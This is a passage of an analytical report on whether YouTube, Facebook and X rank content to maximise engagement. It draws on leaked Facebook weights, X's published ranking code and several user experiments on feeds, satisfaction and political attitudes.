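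The researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users changed, so the result demonstrates an incentive but doesn't measure its strength among real people. They did not test YouTube's system. Chen and colleagues' recommender also had a time horizon of 4 to 10 hours, so it would have gained little from slowly changing someone's tastes, though it could have gained from changing their mood within an evening.

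### Recommenders built from language models

YouTube has since started building recommenders from large language models, the software behind chatbots. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes one that proposes candidate videos, both long and short, for billions of users. It represents each video by a short sequence of codes based on its content and on which videos people watch together. The engineers continue training a language model on data that is half video descriptions and half watch histories, which include how long people watched. They then train it to produce the codes of the video a user will click next.

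That last step introduces the system's aim. The correct answers are videos that users clicked, and each click has a "handcrafted reward signal". Because training is expensive, the engineers use the reward to choose which clicks go into the training data. He and colleagues say that the reward aligns with user experience, but they don't give its formula. Some of YouTube's priorities are thus built into the data, as in the design that Moehring and colleagues describe, and would not show up in the weights of the later ranking formula.

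Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens are All You Need*, use similar codes to make YouTube's recommenders cheaper to run. In one homepage test, they replaced the system's separate record for every video with the codes, and the "top-line metrics", which they don't name, stayed flat. Click-through rates rose by 0.59 to 1.11 per cent on the measures they used to show that the system was better at surfacing new videos. In other tests, "satisfied engagement" rose by 0.09 per cent across the site and 0.80 per cent on the page where people watch videos.

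The name suggests that YouTube now prefers to count engagement that comes with some sign of satisfaction, much like valued watch time. YouTube stopped ranking by clicks alone fourteen years ago, but clicks are still the events that He and colleagues' model learns from, and one of the measures Li and colleagues use to judge success.

### Tests from outside

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested whether rejecting a video changes what YouTube recommends. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to groups whose buttons sent YouTube different kinds of feedback, or none. It then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

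Compared with sending no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of these unwanted recommendations, and removing the video from the watch history prevented 29 per cent. "Dislike" prevented 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent. YouTube replied that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers.

The result is awkward for a company that says it maximises satisfaction, since pressing "Not interested" is about as clear a stated preference as a viewer can give. YouTube may expect people to watch the similar videos anyway, or it may treat the button as a rejection of only one video. The test can't separate these explanations, though Zhao and colleagues' paper shows that the ranking model did at least predict dismissals.

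Other audits have tested whether YouTube's recommender steers users towards political extremes, which critics often treat as a symptom of maximising engagement. Such audits need to separate the recommender's influence from the user's own choices. To do this, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots*, gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. One account then played the videos the person actually watched next, while others used simple rules to pick from YouTube's recommendations.

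The accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people did, and the difference was largest for people who had watched the most partisan material. When accounts with partisan histories switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside the video reflected the change after about 30 videos, whatever their earlier history. The homepage adjusted more slowly.

This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommender pushes moderate viewers to the extremes, at least after the company's 2019 changes. It is weaker evidence about what the recommender aims for, because a system that maximised watch time might also recommend moderate videos if more people watched them to the end. The bots also have no preference about how long they watch, so they can't show whether YouTube keeps people watching longer than they would like.

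In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how slanted recommendations affect people's opinions. They built a site that resembled YouTube and used its real videos and recommendations, but changed the mix so that some participants got balanced suggestions and others got slanted ones. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, even heavy-handed changes to the recommendations had limited effects on policy views.

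The experiments exposed people to slanted recommendations only briefly, so they don't show what months of exposure would do. They also measured political attitudes rather than compulsive viewing, which is closer to the harm at issue in the 2026 jury verdict against YouTube. The researchers chose the slant themselves, so the results are not evidence of what YouTube aims for.

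## Facebook: ranking posts by predicted interactions

In January 2018 Facebook accepted that people would spend less time on its main feed, then called the News Feed, in return for more interaction between them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told product managers to change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions", which employees shortened to MSI.

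Adam Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, publicly explained the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). Facebook would predict which posts a person might want to discuss with friends and rank them higher, such as a friend's request for travel tips or a news article that gets people talking. It would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and businesses. It would also continue to demote "engagement bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting.

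Before the 2018 change, the feed already took account of how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post when ranking posts. The change altered how much these actions counted, depending on who was interacting with whom.

Zuckerberg gave well-being as the reason for the change. Research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with others. He expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall, but thought the business would benefit in the long run. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describes a second motive that Facebook publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. In an internal training video,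 one employee gave both reasons, saying that the company had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies with too much video and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

### The weights

In an engineering post, Facebook (2021) describes a ranking formula that, like the hypothetical platform's, is a weighted sum of predicted actions. The weights can vary between people, so that likes count for more for someone who mostly expresses themselves through likes. The post doesn't include the actual weights, but the leaked documents do.

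Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook measured the success of the change with a points system: a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report on the same leak, describes similar weights in the ranking formula. Facebook was thus judging the feed by much the same actions that the feed was built to produce, and it could not tell from the points or the weights whether a post was drawing comments for bad reasons.

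Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this in autumn 2018. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, but Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously and warned in a memo of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

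The best-known weight is the one for the angry face, one of five emoji reactions that Facebook had added beside the like button. Merrill and Oremus trace its fall:

| Date | Weight of "angry" | Weight of "love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose that a post about a political scandal has the predicted probabilities below for a particular user, and that the weight for a significant comment stayed at 30. The example leaves out the multipliers.

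| Action | Probability | Points with "angry" at 5 | Points with "angry" at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Angry reaction | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Love reaction | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Significant comment | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Score** | | **0.73** | **0.40** |

The scandal post loses 45 per cent of its score. A friend's holiday photo with a 0.20 chance of a like, 0.05 of a love reaction and 0.005 of a significant comment would fall from 0.60 to 0.45, but would now rank above the scandal post. Three-quarters of the scandal post's remaining score comes from comments, however, so if anger also makes people comment, it still raises the post's score.

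Angry reactions contributed a small share of the points Facebook used to rank posts. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, the angry reactions come to about 2 billion points and the love reactions to 55 billion. The weight on anger still mattered because, as Facebook's data scientists found in 2019, angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and on toxic or low-quality political posts.

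The formula also had terms that lowered the scores of such posts, but the reduction could be too small to matter. Facebook might halve the score of a post it considered harmful. An average post scored a few hundred, so this would usually push the post well down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, which would still put them first after halving. Someone who saw only a list of the formula's terms would have thought that Facebook was demoting these posts.

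Some weights reflected Facebook's efforts to promote its products more than how much users valued an action. Facebook often gave new features very high weights to get people to adopt them, and the weight for live video could reach 600. The company's public statements were a poor guide to the weights. In 2017, when an emoji reaction counted for five likes, Facebook told the news site Mashable that it was weighting reactions just "a little more than likes".

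### What Facebook chose to launch

Facebook tested the MSI change in August 2018 and found that time spent had declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Comments were falling more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. The company kept the change, accepting less time spent in exchange for interactions and daily users. YouTube's move to watch time had also improved one measure of engagement while another declined.

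Facebook's public reason for the change was to improve well-being, but that effect was harder to find. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* cites a 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. Another test found that 0.5 per cent more people reported the highest level of satisfaction. But Hagey and Horwitz report that many users surveyed that summer thought their feeds had got worse. Changes to ranking seldom move a measure as broad as well-being enough for a test to detect, so the survey result doesn't show that the change failed. Still, the clear gains were in daily use and interactions.

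One proposal in the documents for undoing some of the damage was to weaken a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening it for posts about health and civic matters, such as politics, reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020.

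Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, then proposed extending the change to other kinds of post. In a memo about the meeting with Zuckerberg in April 2020, she wrote that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This memo is the strongest evidence in the leak for Klenk's premise. It records the chief executive choosing to protect engagement when it conflicted with something else. The word "material" leaves room for a small loss of engagement. Facebook had also just adopted the narrower change for civic and health posts, though Hagey and Horwitz do not report how much it reduced interactions. The memo supports the view that engagement was the main aim for most posts, but it does not show that Facebook would never give up any engagement.

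The dispute over emoji reactions is weaker evidence. In July 2019 staff began circulating a proposal to cut the weight of several reactions to that of a like, or to zero. Managers blocked a worldwide version at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won by not trying to distinguish between different emotions. The recorded reason is that managers were reluctant to judge which feelings are good, not that they feared losing engagement. Another proposal to lower the weight of the angry reaction failed later that year.

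When Facebook set the weight to zero in September 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that their activity didn't change. Facebook could have had these benefits earlier without losing engagement. The three-year delay makes the company look slow and cautious, but caring only about engagement would have given it no reason to resist the change.

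In 2021 Facebook went further and stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told the Wall Street Journal that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The decision followed user surveys and heavy criticism of Facebook's role before the attack on the US Capitol that January, so outside pressure may have influenced it as much as any change in the company's priorities.

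Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing since long before Facebook existed. Backstrom said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook employed a team to limit the harm. Dani Lever, another spokesperson, said the MSI metric was meant to improve people's experience by favouring conversations between family and friends. In these replies, they addressed the policy's effects and the intentions behind it, but did not dispute the weights or Stepanov's account of the meeting.

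### Evidence that Facebook gave up engagement

Facebook announced in early 2018 that changes it had made late in 2017 had cut use by about 50 million hours a day. It accepted this loss deliberately, so it was not maximising time spent in the short run. But it also had a commercial reason to do so, because it was worried that passive video was replacing conversation. It may therefore still have been trying to maximise use over several years.

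Facebook surveys people about how meaningful they found an interaction and whether a post was worth their time. According to its 2021 engineering post, the answers guide the weights it gives to different interactions. If so, a comment counts for more than a like because people say that comments matter more to them. The formula still reflects these stated preferences only indirectly, because the system adds up predicted interactions. A user who says that comments are generally worthwhile may not think so about a furious argument under a BuzzFeed post.

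Facebook has also tried using predicted survey answers directly in ranking. In a 15-day test in 2020, it ranked political content partly by whether people were predicted to say a post was worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*.

The company's data scientists described one experiment of this kind on their blog, *Analytics at Meta* (2023). They sent one group of users only a few notifications, choosing the ones that people would probably rate most highly in a survey. These users were more satisfied, but at first they used Facebook less. The team suspected that satisfaction would eventually lead to more use, so it kept the experiment running. After a year, the users who got fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the others.

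Satisfaction and engagement did not conflict in the long run, so the result doesn't show that Facebook would choose satisfaction if the two did conflict. The data scientists had expected the lost use to return. Instagram's engineers were also concerned about losing use. Meta (2022) describes how they looked for active users who would see the same stories without a daily digest of notifications. It was difficult to avoid picking people who would become less active without the reminders.

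*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, who agreed that platforms care about long-term results but usually base decisions on tests lasting from three days to three months. Platforms commonly use a change's effect on a measure during a short test to predict its later effect on that measure. This generally works. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time.

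Changes to content quality are one of the exceptions. Sigerson and colleagues describe a random group of Facebook users whose ranking formula left out some quality terms, including the ones against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active. A team that relied on the one-month result would have concluded that the quality terms reduced engagement.

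A company that relies on short tests can therefore end up favouring clickbait even if its leaders want people to be happy with the service years later. Facebook kept the quality terms for most users, although early results suggested they reduced activity. This is evidence against the strongest version of Klenk's claim, unless the company was already counting on the later gain.

### The 2020 election experiments

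In 2018, Facebook ran a small test of how its ranking affects people by giving some users a feed sorted mostly by time. Their time on Facebook had fallen by 3 per cent after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

Guess and colleagues (2023) ran a much longer version with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 US presidential election. They moved some American users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, and left others with the usual ranking. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* dates the data to between September and December 2020. The main differences over three months, as reported in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, were large:

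| Effect of the chronological feed | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −20% | −10% |
| Share of views that went to untrustworthy content | +70% | +20% |

The drop in time spent shows that the usual ranking was very good at keeping people on the service. That is consistent with a feed that aimed for engagement, but almost any competent ranking might keep people longer than a list sorted by time, because it can move a close friend's news above a shop's fifth post of the day.

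The second row is more surprising, because Facebook's usual feed showed fewer untrustworthy posts than a feed sorted by time. If untrustworthy posts are so engaging, a feed built for engagement should show more of them. Facebook's formula also included quality terms, which probably explain much of the difference. The result reflects the whole formula, so it can't show what ranking by predicted interactions alone would have done.

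Bagchi and colleagues later found that temporary emergency measures had altered the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison. Facebook had changed its ranking around the election to limit harmful content, and Guy Rosen, the head of its integrity division, told reporters that November that the company had never planned to make the changes permanent. Moving unreliable posts down a ranking has little effect on a feed sorted by time, so if the emergency measures reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed, the experiment made Facebook's ordinary ranking look better than it was. The figure of 70 per cent is therefore unreliable for other months.

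Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a paper on Twitter's feed, points out that the experiment couldn't capture changes in what people post. If the ranking rewards outrage, politicians may write angrier posts, which would also reach users with chronological feeds.

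There is some evidence that Facebook's 2018 change led political parties to post more negative content. In a 2019 internal report, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. One party's estimate is weak evidence, and the party may have used Facebook as an excuse. But an experiment that changes the feeds of a sample of users for three months could not have detected a shift in what parties post.

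### Time spent in Meta's 2025 earnings call

Meta's message to investors in 2025 had a different emphasis from Zuckerberg's 2018 announcement. On its October 2025 earnings call, the company said that better recommendations had increased time spent by 5 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Threads, its text-based network, as the marketing news site PPC Land reported. Meta also said that time spent watching video on Instagram had risen by more than 30 per cent in a year.

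In 2018 Zuckerberg treated the growth of passive video as a threat to users' well-being. By 2025 Meta was presenting growth in video time as a success, and its short videos, called Reels, were bringing in advertising revenue at an annual rate of more than $50 billion. People may enjoy today's videos more than the ones Facebook showed less often in 2017, but time spent can't show whether they do.

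A company normally has to compare users who have the new version with users who don't before it can credit a gain to ranking. Meta is therefore almost certainly measuring time spent when it tests changes to its recommendations, and it regards an increase as an achievement. Time is likely one of the metrics it uses to decide what to launch, but this evidence doesn't show that it is the decisive one. Investors care about time because it lets Meta show more ads, so Meta has a reason to mention it even if its teams also reject changes that users dislike.

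In its public description of the Facebook feed, Meta gives the goal as showing people posts that they "find valuable" and doesn't mention time. To learn whether value or time takes priority, we would need to know whether Meta launched a change that made the feed more valuable to users but reduced the time they spent on it. An earnings call is unlikely to include such a case. The internal Instagram documents that juries saw in 2026 are more likely to.

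## X: published ranking code and tests on users

Facebook's ranking weights were leaked, but X, called Twitter until July 2023, published its own. It released much of the code for its main feed, For You, in March 2023, about five months after Elon Musk bought the company, and published a redesigned system in 2026. Two groups of independent researchers also tested the feed on users in 2023, so outsiders can compare a published formula with experiments from the same year.

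### The 2023 weights

The 2023 formula added up the weighted probabilities of ten actions, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists the weight of a like as 0.5, a reply as 13.5, and a reply that the post's author engages with as 75. A 1 per cent chance of a reply therefore added as many points as a 27 per cent chance of a like. A report to the moderators had a weight of about −369, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a newsletter article on the later code.

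Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, welcomed the large weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds by marking posts they don't want. The weight on replies had the same flaw as Facebook's points for comments, in that angry ones counted as much as friendly ones.

Other experts doubted how much the release revealed. Solomon Messing, in a commentary for the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, called it "highly redacted", but had no reason to think the published parts were fake. Many readers focused on a label in the code, "author_is_republican". Fortune's *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers jeers confusion* (2023) reported that observers had pointed out that the code didn't show what the company did with such labels.

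### The 2026 system

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish X's new ranking code within a week and to repeat this every four weeks. X published it on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Major updates followed on 15 May and 13 August.

When someone opens the feed, the system collects a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the person follows. A model finds others by representing the person and each post as lists of numbers and picking posts whose lists closely match the person's. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then uses the person's recent likes, replies and other actions to make about sixty predictions for each candidate. These include whether the person will like, repost, click, reply, mute or report, and how many seconds they will spend looking at the post. The system multiplies each prediction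 by a weight and adds the results to get the post's score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the August code, explains that the model's predictions for one post don't depend on the other candidates.

*X For You Feed Algorithm*, the notes to the January release from xAI, Musk's AI company, says the engineers "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". They no longer tell the model which facts about a post matter. But someone still has to decide what the feed should favour by choosing the weights in the sum, which are constants in a configuration file.

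X at first withheld those constants "for security reasons", as Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* reported, so outsiders knew less about the new weights than about the old ones. The May update added a script for running the models. But Roberg, in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the release lacked more than sixty settings that the feed's own code relied on, including the weights for likes and reports. The August update supplied them. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists the main ones:

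| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening a link in it | 0.2 |
| Looking at it, per second | 0.004 |
| Visiting the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
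| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Users soon divided the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5, and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a correction that X's engineers added to the code on 14 August. The weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. At that rate, predicted reports subtract, on average, less than half as many points as predicted likes add.

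According to another comment in the code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how rare the action is. The weight of 20 for copying a link may therefore mean that X highly values private recommendations, or mostly that few people make them.

The negative weights can outweigh engagement. Suppose the model predicts a 3 per cent chance that a viewer will reply to a post that mocks the other party, which adds 0.15 points to the post's score. A 0.4 per cent chance that the viewer will press "not interested" would subtract 0.17 points, more than cancelling that gain. A 0.1 per cent chance would subtract only 0.04. Someone who often argues with such posts and never presses the button will therefore tend to see them near the top.

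Almost everything that enters the score is a prediction of user behaviour. The closest thing to a stated preference is "not interested" and the other negative buttons. X's feed has a slot for a survey in twelfth place, but none of the weights Foreground Digital lists is for a predicted survey answer. YouTube and Facebook have both used such predictions.

X adjusts the scores after adding them up. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third about 44 per cent. The system can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place, and a final step moves similar posts apart. These steps give up some predicted engagement on the page being shown, but X may expect to recover it later if variety keeps people coming back or a new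 author turns out to be popular.

Other rules remove posts altogether for spam, malicious links or some sexual content, and are stricter for posts from strangers than for posts from accounts the viewer follows. One filter, required by Brazilian electoral law, removes certain posts from recommendations during the country's 2026 elections. These rules show that the feed doesn't maximise engagement without limit, though a filter required by law is weak evidence about X's own priorities.

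### What the code leaves open

The August release doesn't allow anyone to reproduce a real user's feed. X published the ranking weights and the code for training the model whose probabilities those weights multiply, with synthetic data to try the code on. But *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory, notes that the release omits the trained model's live parameters, the method for compiling each user's history, and the advertising auction.

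The inventory of published material lists no launch metrics either. The code can withhold a chosen percentage of posts from viewers as an experiment, and some settings vary between experimental groups. X can clearly test changes, but the code doesn't show whether it chooses between versions by replies, time spent, returning users or how happy users are.

In July 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a boost for posts by people who follow each other. Without it, Bier wrote, friends appeared less often in the replies, which felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize", according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. In the code, the boost raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts by mutual followers. X said it wanted more pleasant conversation, and it pursued this by giving predicted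 replies more weight, much as Facebook did with meaningful social interactions. If the boost had made replies friendlier but fewer, X's decision whether to keep it would have shown which it valued more. X hasn't published test results that show whether this happened.

Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to release the whole codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews in *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). But Social Media Today reported in January that X had not kept the 2023 weights up to date as Musk had pledged, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

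*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) is the most thorough outside examination. It covers the 2025 release of X's older code, which ran to about 615,000 lines and added xAI's language model, Grok, to moderation and ranking. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it. In 13 places they could trace no further because the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released.

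The parts that decide which posts to remove and how to rank the rest were among the hardest to inspect. Often the code showed only a call to another service, or just the service's name. Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to settings in old code that the current system no longer used, which a careless reader could have mistaken for parts of the current ranking. The August 2026 release filled some of the gaps they describe, including the missing weights.

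The move to one large neural network worries some researchers for another reason. One researcher Engadget interviewed about the January release said that even the engineers who work on these systems were losing the ability to understand their decisions. The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, also doubted that partial publication would bring clarity, because Grok's role in choosing posts was unclear. These experts are right that nobody can tell from the code why the model expects a particular person to reply to a particular post. But the weights and the launch metrics matter more for determining what the system aims for, and X could publish both even if nobody understood the network.

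The weights may already be out of date. In October 2026 Musk said that X was building models to better predict how long users view posts and whether they finish reading them, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Like YouTube's move from clicks to watch time, the change would shift emphasis from one kind of engagement to another.

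### Asking users about the posts

X's formula could serve users well if people mostly reply to, share and linger over posts they are glad to see. Smitha Milli and five colleagues tested this in February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter released its code. Their study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

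Each participant installed a browser extension that hid the page while it saved the first ten tweets of their ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. This chronological feed was a good comparison because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets however Twitter sorts them.

Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, usually around twenty, in a random order that mixed the two feeds. For each tweet, they said which emotions they thought the author was expressing, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also said how partisan the tweet was, whether it was hostile to the author's political opponents, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

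The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the ranked feed differs from the chronological one. A standard deviation measures how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

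The ranked feed's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the text of the tweets and found a similar pattern, so the result doesn't depend only on how participants perceived the people who wrote them.

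The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies test whether their rankings bring users back, and a good mood might do that. The ranked feed did make people slightly happier, but it also made them angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to Klenk's premise. People said they wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed noticeably less than those in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the service. For tweets overall, people slightly preferred the ranked feed's selection.

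### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the survey answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They then took the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed.

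Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People said they wanted fewer hostile tweets, but largely meant tweets hostile to their own side. As a side effect, a feed that followed their answers could expose them to fewer opposing views than the engagement-based one did.

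Milli and colleagues found a possible remedy, which was to break ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side. This sharply reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. This version relies on the designers' judgement that hostility is bad as well as on users' stated preferences.

The third feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected. With millions to draw from, it might have included civil tweets from the other side that people were glad to read. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. People may also judge tweets differently when rating them in a survey than when scrolling.

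### Turning the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of weeks of use, whereas Milli and colleagues asked about individual tweets. The survey company YouGov recruited active X users in the United States, and 4,965 completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to keep that setting for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. About 85 per cent said they had complied always or most of the time.

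Before the study, 76 per cent of participants used X's default algorithmic feed, and the rest used the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one that turned the algorithm on for users of the chronological feed and one that turned it off for users of the algorithmic feed.

| Outcome | Chronological users: kept it | Chronological users: switched | Algorithmic users: kept it | Algorithmic users: switched |
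|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also made people's political opinions more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policies and current events. Besides the items in the table, people gave higher priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration, inflation and crime. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Party loyalty, dislike of the other party and well-being did not change significantly.

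Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on opinions, and engagement fell by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance. Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference mainly by the accounts people follow. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, even the chronological version of their feed contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who have used the algorithmic feed for years have probably made such choices already, and turning it off doesn't change which accounts they follow.

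This could also explain why the Meta experiments, which only turned the algorithm off, found no political effects. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because Gauthier and colleagues did not turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people. They instead compared two groups that had chosen different settings before the study. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences left the results unchanged, but people who choose the chronological feed might also react more strongly to new content for reasons the survey didn't capture.

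The researchers also recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. News organisations supplied 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feed and 11 per cent in the algorithmic one. Political activists' share was higher in the algorithmic feed (27 per cent, compared with 22), as was that of entertainment accounts (52 per cent, compared with 42). Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts about 3 per cent more common, although liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds.

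### Reading the experiments with the code

Neither experiment can show what X's ranking aims for. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. This gap is not direct evidence of ranking for engagement, because a chronological feed shows the newest posts, which have had little time to collect likes, and a post that X shows to more people will collect more likes. The higher use of the algorithmic feed is as ambiguous here as in the Meta experiments.

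The shift in opinions is even harder to trace to an aim. Outsiders can't tell whether X favoured conservative activists deliberately or because their posts drew more replies. The Twitter researchers who found that the service amplified right-wing voices couldn't tell either. An earlier study, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, before Musk bought the service. Musk's preferences therefore can't be the whole explanation, but they could have added to the effect by 2023.

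Ranking only by engagement would produce the dissatisfaction that Milli and colleagues measured, but so would poor predictions of which political posts users would value, even if the company wanted to please them. Twitter could record every reply, but it seldom asked people what they thought of a post.

The published formula makes the first explanation more likely. In 2023 it gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, whatever the reply's tone, and people who are angry about politics often reply. Survey answers from the experiments show that replies and reposts were a poor guide to what people want from political posts, which the code alone could not show.

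The published formula may not exactly match the one X used during the experiments, because X can change its weights at any time. Milli and colleagues collected their data shortly before X released the code, and Gauthier and colleagues collected theirs a few months after. Neither group varied the weights, so they couldn't test whether the emphasis on replies caused the anger. X has since replaced the whole prediction model and cut the weight of an ordinary reply to 10 times that of a like, so the 2023 effect sizes may not hold for today's feed.

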